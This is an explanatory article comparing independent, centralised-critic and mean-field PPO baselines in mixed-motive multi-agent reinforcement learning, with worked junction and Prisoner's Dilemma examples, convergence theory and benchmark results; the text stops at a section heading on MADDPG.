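# Independent learners, centralised critics and mean-field methods as baselines in mixed multi-agent reinforcement learning

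## What problem do these algorithms share, and how do they differ?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that scored well. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same idea to several programs, or agents, that act in one environment at the same time, such as robots in a warehouse or cars on a roundabout. Each agent's score then depends partly on what the others do. Sometimes all the agents work for one common score, but often they have separate scores. Each car on a roundabout, for example, has its own destination, but any two cars do badly if they collide.

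Researchers who propose a new algorithm for this kind of problem usually compare it with a few established ones on the same task. Many of these build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose learning method from 2017. Independent PPO (IPPO) lets each agent learn alone. During training, multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds information about all the agents, and mean-field policy optimisation (MFPO) adds an average over the agents nearby. Coordinated policy optimisation (CoPO) changes the agent's objective by rewarding it partly for its neighbours' success. Because MAPPO and MFPO change only the information used in training, the four algorithms do not form a single scale from selfish to cooperative.

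### The game the agents play

The usual formal model is a Markov game with partial observation. As defined in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), it includes a set of $n$ agents, a set of states, a starting distribution over those states, and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and a reward function. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_{i,t}$, which may be incomplete or noisy, and picks an action $a_{i,t}$. The agents' actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, and agent $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,t} = R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1})$. This repeats until the game reaches a terminal state or a time limit. "Markov" means that the next state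 depends only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier states or actions.

For *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) built traffic simulations to test CoPO. The state covers every vehicle on the road, up to 40 at the start of an episode, but each car observes only a simplified lidar reading and some data about itself. It acts through continuous low-level controls.

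The reward functions determine what kind of game it is. If all agents have the same reward function, the game is cooperative. If the rewards always sum to zero, as in chess, it is competitive. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' rewards partly agree and partly conflict. The same physical set-up can be cooperative or mixed-motive, depending on the rewards. Albrecht and colleagues use a grid world in which robots collect items, some of which need two robots to lift. If every robot receives the same reward whenever any of them collects an item, the game is cooperative. If only the robots that lifted the item are rewarded, the game is mixed-motive, because each robot has a reason to reach items first but still needs help with the heavy ones.

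Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of mixed-motive test environments, point out that the balance between cooperation and competition is a matter of degree, and that behaviour can change qualitatively as the balance shifts. They also observe that benchmark designers have covered the range between the two extremes less systematically than the extremes themselves. The term "Dec-POMDP" can mislead readers about whether a problem is cooperative, because its use varies. Albrecht and colleagues reserve it for games with a common reward, but Peng and colleagues apply it to traffic in which every car has its own reward.

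The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the textbook's version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −5. Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. Games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does are called social dilemmas.

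Traffic often has a different reward structure. Suppose two cars reach a junction together and each must choose Go or Yield. The first number in each cell is car A's reward and the second is car B's.

| | B: Go | B: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Go** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **A: Yield** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each car's best choice depends on what the other does. Go is better if the other car yields (3 rather than 0), and Yield is better if the other car goes (1 rather than −10). The cars therefore have a coordination problem over who goes first. They also have a conflict, because the car that goes first gets the higher payoff (3 rather than 1). The conflict is mild because the total payoff is 4 whichever car goes first, and only the split changes.

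The junction resembles the game of Chicken, except that it is a failure if both cars yield, though a much less serious one than a crash. In the textbook's Chicken, two players who both back down get 6 each, close to the best individual result of 7. At the junction, two cars that both yield get nothing, and each would have done better if the other had gone.

### What PPO computes

An agent's policy, written $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, gives the probability of each action for a given observation. (Strictly it may depend on the whole history of observations; many papers write only the latest one.) The return is the sum of the agent's rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

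$$G_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma r_{i,t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

The value $V_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$, given how all the agents currently behave. The action value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent's first action is $a$. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, define the advantage as $A_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

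Nobody knows these values in advance, so a neural network, the critic, learns to estimate $V$ from experience. The simplest estimate of the advantage then compares what happened over one step with what the critic expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 5 from both the old state and the new one, the agent receives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $\delta_t = 1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 5 = 0.5$, so the action turned out slightly better than predicted. PPO implementations usually add up such terms over many steps, $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on later rewards rather than on the critic's predictions.

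A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. The difficulty is how far to go on one batch of experience. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch for several rounds of updates, which with the plain method often produced destructively large changes. Their answer is the clipped objective, which PPO maximises:

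$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$\theta$ is the weights of the policy network, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the steps in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the new policy's probability of taking the action chosen at step $t$, divided by the probability under the old policy that collected the data, so it starts at 1. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

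Clipping removes the gain from changing an action's probability too far in the right direction, but keeps the penalty for changing it in the wrong one. If an action has an advantage of +2, the objective reaches 2.4 when the new policy makes the action 1.2 times as likely as before, and rises no further. If the advantage is −2, the objective stops improving once the ratio of new to old probability falls to 0.8. But if that ratio has risen to 1.5, the objective uses the unclipped value of −3 because it is lower than the clipped one, and the update still pushes the probability back down.

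Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit. The second average is negative because of one task, on which the version without a limit ended up far worse than random.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping in PPO limits the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities, but not the ratio itself. One network produces the probabilities for every situation, so an update driven by some samples can push the ratio for others out of range. Ivanov and colleagues write that the PPO loss keeps the policy inside a trust region, meaning within a bounded distance of the old policy, which is a common description but a little too strong. The book also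 notes that clipping does not guarantee safety; even a very small policy change may make a car pull out too early.

The rest of the algorithm is a loop. It runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in many parallel copies of the environment, and computes the advantages. It then updates the policy in several passes over the data, trains the critic to match the returns, and repeats with fresh data. Many versions add a small bonus for randomness in the policy to keep the agent exploring.

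### Why several learners are harder than one

The first complication is non-stationarity. From any one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment, and because they are learning too, the environment seems to change. At the junction, while car B still chooses at random, going half the time, car A earns an average of −3.5 from Go and 0.5 from Yield. If B later learns to go only one time in ten, A averages 1.7 from Go and 0.1 from Yield. Go is now the better action, although the road, the cars and the payoff for each pair of actions are the same. Convergence proofs for ordinary reinforcement learning assume that the environment does not change in this way. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the known guarantees for several agents learning at once hold only in restricted games, some of them with just two agents and two actions.

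Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, noticed that part of the problem disappears in theory if the learner knows every agent's action. Given the state and all the actions, the probabilities for the next state stay the same even when the agents' policies change. The return still changes with those policies, because it also depends on what the other agents do later.

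A separate difficulty is credit assignment, working out which agent's action caused a shared outcome. Suppose three robots in the grid world all try to lift, one item comes up, and all three receive +1. One robot was trying to lift a different item that was too heavy for it, so it contributed nothing, but its learning algorithm still reinforces the failed attempt. With many agents, the useful signal can vanish. When Peng and colleagues trained IPPO agents on the average reward of all the cars on the road, no car reached its destination in any of five traffic environments, which they attributed to the weak link between one car's behaviour and the average. Individual rewards reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a car's crash may be caused by another car.

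The same issue now arises in teams of language-model agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training every agent in the team on a single collective advantage, without dividing the credit among them. Other recent systems estimate each agent's contribution, for instance by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without that agent.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the usual response to both problems. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, compares it with two alternatives. In the first, a central controller chooses every agent's action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents need fast and reliable communication. In the second, each agent learns and acts alone. CTDE uses information from all agents during training, which is easy to supply in a simulator,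 but each finished policy needs only its own agent's observations. PPO suits CTDE well because the deployed agent does not need the critic, which can therefore use information that is available only during training, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that the central infrastructure for training may not be feasible where the system is fully distributed or privacy matters. The extra information also does not always help. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that centralised and decentralised critics each have advantages and drawbacks.

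*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CTDE a "design principle" rather than one algorithm, and the term is loosely defined. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes anything shared in training that would be unavailable in execution, even network weights. By that standard, IPPO counts as CTDE whenever its agents share parameters by training one common network, even though its critic has no information about other agents, so readers can infer little from the label about what information a critic used.

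### Two separate choices

A baseline is a known method that researchers run under the same conditions as a new one to measure what the new one adds. Researchers often use IPPO for this. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) builds its proposed method on IPPO and also uses IPPO as the main comparison, so the difference between the two is small and easy to identify. Albrecht and colleagues note that independent learners, though simple, often perform competitively with far more elaborate algorithms.

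It is also hard to predict which baseline will perform better. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources across a network of centres, MAPPO finished with an average reward of −5.68 and IPPO with −17.81. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, the ranking varied by scenario, with IPPO beating MAPPO in three. Both tasks are cooperative, so the results don't show how the baselines compare when agents' interests conflict.

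All the PPO variants can share the clipped objective unchanged. What distinguishes them enters through the advantage, and for agent $i$ the one-step estimate has two places where something can vary:

$$\delta_{i,t} = \tilde{r}_{i,t} + \gamma V_i(x_{i,t+1}) - V_i(x_{i,t})$$

The critic's input $x_i$ may be the agent's own observation, that observation plus an average over its neighbours, the observations of all agents, or the full state. The training reward $\tilde{r}_i$ may be the agent's individual reward, a team reward shared by all agents, or a mixture. Ivanov and colleagues write a simple mixture as $(1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda\,SW(\mathbf{r})$, where $SW$ combines all agents' rewards, for example by adding them, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully social one. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the advantage estimate. In every case, the policy takes only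 local input.

A better-informed critic leaves the payoffs in the junction game unchanged and affects only how accurately the cars learn about them. A team reward changes the payoffs. If both cars receive the average, 3 and 1 become 2 and 2, and neither has a reason to prefer going first. But a team reward can also leave a car's own passengers worse off. Ivanov and colleagues describe a fully cooperative car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely, because letting the others pass lowers the average arrival time.

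The baselines fall into place as follows.

| Critic's input in training | Individual reward | Mixed reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own observation | IPPO | CoPO | IPPO with team reward |
| Own observation plus neighbours' average | MFPO | – | – |
| All observations or full state | MAPPO with separate rewards | – | MAPPO as usual in cooperative tasks |

MAPPO appears twice because its name specifies the critic but not the reward. Most tests of it use cooperative tasks with a team reward, but the algorithm doesn't require one. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) trains MAPPO with a critic that uses all the agents' observations and produces a separate estimate for each agent, based on that agent's own reward. Lowe and colleagues had already given each agent its own centralised critic in 2017 so that the agents' rewards could differ or conflict. Names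 also vary between papers. The CoPO paper calls IPPO "IPO", and some driving studies call a version of MAPPO "CPPO".

Although CoPO's training draws on the neighbours' rewards, its critics take only the agent's own observation as input. Comparing CoPO with IPPO therefore tests the change of reward together with CoPO's procedure for learning the mixture, while comparing MFPO with IPPO tests the change of critic. CoPO and MFPO differ in both reward and critic, so a gap between them could come from either change or both. The blank cells are also possible algorithms. Peng and colleagues ran CoPO with centralised critics as well, and found lower success rates and, in some environments, unstable training.

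Some recent work deliberately varies either the reward or the learning algorithm while holding the other fixed. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* uses the same MAPPO learner for every candidate reward, so that differences in the outcome come from the reward. Pant and Yu do this on a larger scale. They separate each environment's payoffs from the reward that the agents train on, which comes in private, integrated and cooperative versions. They trained 16 algorithms on all 20 of their environments under each version, with seven random seeds apiece.

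## How does independent PPO work, and where does it fail?

IPPO trains each agent with ordinary PPO on its own observations and rewards, as if it were the only agent. This simplification makes IPPO easy to run and means it needs little compute, but it also causes IPPO's weaknesses. The example of the two cars at the junction illustrates several of them.

### One training iteration

Suppose each car starts with a policy that picks Go half the time. Each iteration begins with both cars running their current policies for a fixed number of meetings. After each meeting, car A stores its own observation, its action, the probability its policy gave that action, and its reward, but not what car B did.

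Car A then estimates advantages. Against a partner that goes half the time, Go earns −3.5 on average and Yield earns 0.5, so a well-trained critic predicts the average of the two, −1.5. If A goes and B yields, A receives 3, and the estimated advantage is 4.5. If both go, it is −8.5. The critic has the same input in both cases and makes the same prediction, so B's choice adds noise to A's learning signal. Over many meetings, the estimates average −2 for Go and +2 for Yield.

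The clipped update therefore makes Yield more likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once the probability of Yield has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of Go has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The car uses the same data to update the critic's weights $\phi$ to reduce the squared error $(V_\phi(o_{i,t}) - \hat{R}_{i,t})^2$, where $\hat{R}_{i,t}$ is the return the car collected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Family*, a page in the documentation of the MARLlib software library, describes this critic update. The car then discards the batch and collects a new one.

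Car B has meanwhile done the same. In A's batch, Yield was better than Go by 4 points, but now that B goes only 40% of the time, the difference is 2.6. Every IPPO update uses data about partners that have changed by the time the update takes effect.

### Parameter sharing and agent indicators

Independent learners became a standard baseline long before PPO. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, compared independent hunters with several kinds of cooperating hunters as they chased randomly moving prey on a grid. Each independent hunter ran Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of every action in every situation. The independent hunters did well when one hunter could catch a prey alone. When a catch required two, they did much worse than hunters that could sense their partner. They could not tell whether their partner was near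 or far, and the two often chased different prey.

More information did not always help in Tan's experiments. When hunters could see only a short distance, those that shared their sightings learned worse than independent ones, because a scout could not stay with a prey long enough to be useful. In another variant, two hunters updated and used one common policy. They learned faster than independent hunters but reached the same final performance.

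That last variant is an early form of parameter sharing, which is now common in IPPO. All agents use one policy network and one critic network, and each feeds in its own observation. Every agent's experience trains the same weights, so ten agents supply ten times as much data per step as one. The agents can still act differently when they observe different things. Sharing is optional, and it requires agents with the same kinds of observations and actions. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, which studies teams of dissimilar agents, gives each agent its own policy and critic.

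Sharing parameters causes problems when agents need to behave differently but receive similar observations. The usual remedy is an agent indicator, an extra input that contains the agent's number. *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2022) tested indicators in the video game Pong. Without them, almost every algorithm with shared parameters struggled to learn, because the network's input did not identify the paddle it was controlling. The exception was a version of MAPPO with memory, which could infer this from earlier observations and actions. In Space Invaders, where both players have the same task, indicators made no noticeable difference.

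### The junction with and without sharing

Let $q$ be the probability that the other car goes. Going then earns $-10q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 13q$ on average, and yielding earns $q$. The advantage of going over yielding is

$$(3 - 13q) - q = 3 - 14q$$

This is positive when $q$ is below 3/14 (about 21%) and negative when it is above.

If the cars share parameters and have identical observations, they always have the same probability of going. Both learn to go more often when this probability is below 3/14 and less often when it is above. They therefore settle at 3/14, apart from sampling noise, and crash in $(3/14)^2$, or 4.6%, of their meetings.

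With separate parameters, this point is unstable. Suppose car A goes 25% of the time and car B 20%. For A, the advantage of going is $3 - 14 \times 0.20 = 0.2$, so it learns to go more. For B it is $3 - 14 \times 0.25 = -0.5$, so it learns to go less. The gap widens until one car always goes and the other always yields. Chance differences early in training determine which one goes.

| | Shared parameters, identical observations | Separate parameters |
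|---|---|---|
| Both go (crash) | 4.6% | 0% |
| Both yield | 61.7% | 0% |
| One goes, one yields | 33.7% | 100% |
| Average reward | 0.21 each | 3 and 1 |

Both columns use the same rewards, critic information and learning rule, so parameter sharing alone can cause a coordination failure. If only one of two methods shares parameters, a comparison between them may therefore measure the effect of sharing rather than other differences between the methods.

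The loss can be much larger with more agents. According to MARLlib's documentation, sharing parameters can lead to an exponentially worse result. For example, ten agents might score only if five particular agents choose one action and the other five choose another. Agents with separate policies can learn this perfectly, but agents that share a policy and cannot tell themselves apart can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

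Separate parameters solve the junction problem only because the same two cars keep meeting. Suppose 14 cars with separate policies meet in random pairs and cannot recognise one another. In the only stable outcome where each car always takes the same action, three cars go and eleven yield. Two of the cars that go still meet and crash in 3.3% of meetings. The cars need observations that differ in a way that indicates which one should go. If each car can see whether the other is on its left or right, a shared policy can learn to give way to the car on the right. Sharing parameters then helps, because every car learns the same rule.

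### What theory guarantees

Q-learning and several policy-gradient methods provably reach an optimal policy when a single agent learns in a fixed environment with finitely many states. With several learners, the environment that agent $i$ faces has the transition probabilities

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. Whenever those policies change, $P_i$ changes too, and the proofs no longer apply. There is also no single best policy to converge to, so theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

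Independent policy gradients do have guarantees in Markov potential games. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define these as games with a single function $\Phi$, the potential, that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent switches from policy $\pi_i'$ to $\pi_i$ while the others stay the same, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own value:

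$$\Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = V^i_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

Each agent that follows its own gradient then also climbs $\Phi$, so the agents behave like one learner with one objective. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents come within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ with exact gradients, or $1/\epsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from samples. (This $\epsilon$ is an error tolerance, not PPO's clipping range.) *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduced the sample requirement to $1/\epsilon^5$. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step, and reduced the number of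 iterations with exact values to order $1/\epsilon$, the same as for a single agent.

None of these results covers PPO. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) lists it as unknown whether trust-region methods, the family PPO comes from, converge in these games.

Learners that are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium may still reach a bad one. The junction is a potential game, and one potential function $\Phi$ is 0 if both cars go, 8 if both yield and 11 if exactly one goes. Its equilibria include the two outcomes in which exactly one car goes, but also the one in which each car goes with probability 3/14 and they sometimes crash. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a potential game, with $\Phi$ equal to 0 when both players cooperate, 1 when one defects and 3 when both do. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the theorem guarantees that selfish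 learners will defect, even though both would do better if they cooperated.

Mixed-motive games with more than one state usually fall outside the theory. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. Whatever the agents do, agent A receives 2 per step in the first state and B receives nothing, while in the second B receives 2 and A nothing. The state stays the same if their actions match and switches if they differ. Taken alone, neither state involves any conflict over actions, but A gains by staying in the first state and B gains by leaving it, and no potential exists for the game as a whole. Such cases cannot arise if each state is a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect which state comes next. Traffic fails this condition because driving determines where the cars are a moment later. The theory still covers some games that fail it, but this has to be shown case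 by case.

For general games, there are negative results. They concern regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight. In games with a single state, simple independent algorithms make average regret vanish, and the agents' average play then approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm makes average regret vanish in all Markov games, even with three players and known rules. The proof relies on the standard assumption that certain equilibrium problems have no efficient solution. If the rules are unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players, even without that assumption. Both results also apply to centralised training, where one program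 computes all the policies, provided the agents randomise independently when they act.

These are worst-case results, and they do not rule out slower algorithms. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an independent method for games with discounted rewards. The method is a form of mirror descent, not PPO, and it runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is somewhat slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

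### The StarCraft result and its explanation

IPPO has so little theory behind it that its reputation rests on experiments. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported the most influential ones in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*. In that benchmark, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI, and all agents receive the same team reward. They ran IPPO with shared parameters on 16 maps, tuning it lightly for each. On several of the hardest maps, IPPO beat methods that used the full state during training. On the corridor map, its median win rate was 80%, while the rate reported for MAPPO was 0%.

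The MAPPO figures came from another group's paper, so differences in implementation could have explained the gap. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore gave their own agents a critic that saw the full state, and performance fell substantially on a selection of hard maps.

To find the cause, they ran IPPO without clipping the policy update, and it did poorly on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not produce the same gains as clipping, so clipping does not seem to help merely by slowing learning down. They suggested that it protects against some forms of non-stationarity by suppressing catastrophic updates. The experiment fits this explanation but does not establish it, because Schulman and colleagues had found on their robot tasks that PPO also needs a limit on policy updates when there is only one agent.

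Yu, Velu and colleagues later tuned both algorithms in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), and most of the gap disappeared. The table gives median win rates (%) on the five maps where the 2020 study compared the two.

| Map | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | MAPPO, as they cited it | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
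| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On 22 of the 23 maps that Yu and colleagues tested, IPPO was within four points of their better MAPPO version. On the other map, a battle of 27 units against 30, it was 24 points behind. They also tested both methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The average scores were almost equal with two players (24.0 for IPPO and 23.9 for MAPPO), but IPPO fell behind with five (20.8 against 23.0). The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that independent learning can be strong, but not that a centralised critic does harm.

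Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, showed that the theory behind PPO does not carry over directly to IPPO. Under that theory, performance improves steadily if each policy change is small. For a team, the change in the joint policy must be small, and the joint policy's ratio of new to old probability is the product of the agents' ratios. If five agents each make an action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 2.5 times as likely. With 40 agents, it becomes almost 1,500 times as likely.

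Sun, Devlin and colleagues then proved a replacement for $N$ cooperating agents. The improvement in agent $k$'s return is at least

$$\frac{G_k}{1-\gamma} - 2N\alpha\,\frac{\gamma\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $G_k$ is the sum of the gains from each agent's new policy, as estimated from the old data, $\xi$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\alpha$ is the sum of all the agents' policy changes. The subtracted term accounts for non-stationarity. It grows with the number of agents through both $N$ and $\alpha$, so larger teams need a narrower clipping range. In their experiments, performance depended strongly on matching the range to the number of agents, which supports the 2020 explanation more directly than the original test did. The same bound applies to MAPPO, because it clips each agent's ratio in the same way.

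The proof assumes that all agents have the same objective. In a mixed-motive game, small policy updates still keep each learner's environment from changing too fast, but an update that raises one agent's return may lower another's.

*Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, still classes IPPO as a heuristic that suffers from non-stationarity. It describes a successor, DPO, in which each agent can optimise its objective alone and the joint policy is guaranteed to improve, though this guarantee is also for a shared reward.

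### Tests across all three kinds of game

Lee and colleagues compared independent and centralised methods on seven environments from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent tasks. Two of the environments were cooperative, three competitive and two mixed. They used five random seeds and did not tune the default settings. Their independent learners included IPPO and the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning.

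DQN did better than IPPO in the competitive games, where algorithms played head to head. DQN won or drew 94% of its games in Boxing, 88% in Pong and 70% in Space War, compared with 68%, 36% and 52% for IPPO and 64%, 40% and 66% for MAPPO. In the cooperative game Space Invaders, MAPPO had the best score, and replacing individual rewards with a team reward did not harm the independent learners. Space Invaders has only two players, so credit assignment is far easier than in the traffic simulations of Peng and colleagues, where a team reward failed.

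The mixed environments are the most relevant here. In Simple Tag, three predators chase one faster prey. In Simple Adversary, two partners try to reach a target without revealing its location to an opponent.

| Average score | IPPO | DQN | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Tag: predator | 2.5 | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| Simple Tag: prey | −47.0 | −4.9 | −20.8 |
| Simple Adversary: partner | 34.2 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
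| Simple Adversary: opponent | −52.7 | −18.2 | −24.9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that independent learners perform well individually in mixed settings but fail to cooperate with allies. The predators' results in Simple Tag support this. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of parameter sharing, but MAPPO's predators did not share parameters either and cooperated much better, so the lack of a centralised critic is a likelier cause. IPPO's prey did not perform well even individually. It lost far more points than the predators gained, so most of its loss must have come from the penalty for leaving the permitted area.

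In Simple Adversary, IPPO's team had by far the highest score, which does not fit the general conclusion. This does not show that its agents cooperated well, because each team faced an opponent trained by the same algorithm, and IPPO's opponent was by far the weakest. A team's score in this kind of test depends on its opponent's skill as well as its own. Lee and colleagues also note that PPO is very sensitive to its settings, so its poor results without tuning are weak evidence about the method itself.

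Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, removed much of that uncertainty by studying the predator and prey problem on a small grid, with every value stored exactly in a table instead of estimated by a neural network. They varied the agents' speed and stamina and found that centralised Q-learning had no consistent advantage. Independent learning often beat it, even when the agents could see everything. The gap between MAPPO and the independent learners in Simple Tag therefore does not generalise to all predator and prey games.

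### Safe choices against an exploring partner

Another characteristic failure of independent learners is relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle on an action that is safe while their partner is still exploring, even though another action would be better once both had learned it.

Suppose two robots can each pick up a small item alone for a reward of 1, or try to lift a heavy one. If both lift, each gets 5, but a robot that lifts alone gets −4. Lifting is therefore the better choice only if the partner lifts more than five times in nine. Early in training, when the partner lifts half the time, lifting earns 0.5 on average, so each robot learns to lift less often. This makes lifting even worse for the other, and soon neither tries. This happens even though the critics are accurate throughout and the robots' interests don't conflict.

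Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO fails in this way in a version of Stag Hunt, a game in which agents must hunt together and receive a penalty for trying alone, but they saw no sign of the problem in StarCraft. They suggest this is because a battle unfolds over many steps, so the agents can build up a difficult joint manoeuvre from easier ones. The cars at the junction also avoid this failure. If both start by going half the time, they both learn to yield at first, but once one yields often enough, going becomes the better choice for the other.

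### Off-policy versions: independent SAC and TD3

PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from data collected by its current policy and then discards that data. Off-policy methods keep past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it many times, so they often need less interaction with the environment. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), both from 2018, are the usual off-policy choices for continuous actions such as steering. Their independent versions give each agent its own observations, rewards and stored experience, as IPPO does.

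Both methods learn action values $Q(o,a)$ instead of $V(o)$. They train two critics and use the lower of the two estimates, because a policy that seeks out high values will otherwise exploit the critic's errors. TD3 learns one definite action for each observation and adds random noise to explore. It updates the policy less often than the critics, which is the delay in its name. SAC keeps a random policy and adds a bonus for randomness to the objective itself. Its critics learn to match the target

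$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{j=1,2} Q_j(o',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid o')\right)$$

where $o'$ is the next observation, $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

When several agents learn at once, a replay buffer makes non-stationarity worse because it holds reactions from partners that have since changed their behaviour. Suppose half of car A's stored meetings date from when B went half the time, and half from after B learned to go one time in ten. Averaged over the buffer, Go earns −0.9 and Yield 0.3, so A learns to yield. Against B's current behaviour, Go would earn 1.7 and Yield 0.1. IPPO's data are at most one iteration old, so it corrects such errors sooner. How much this matters depends on the task. DQN, which also learns from a replay buffer, beat IPPO in all three competitive games in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

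## What does a centralised critic change?

Replay buffers mislead independent learners because the stored rewards depend on other agents' actions, which the learners do not record. A centralised critic can take those actions, or the other agents' observations, as input during training. The three standard designs, MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO, differ in what the critic estimates and whose reward it predicts. These differences determine how well each design suits agents with separate rewards.

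### MADDPG: a critic for each agent

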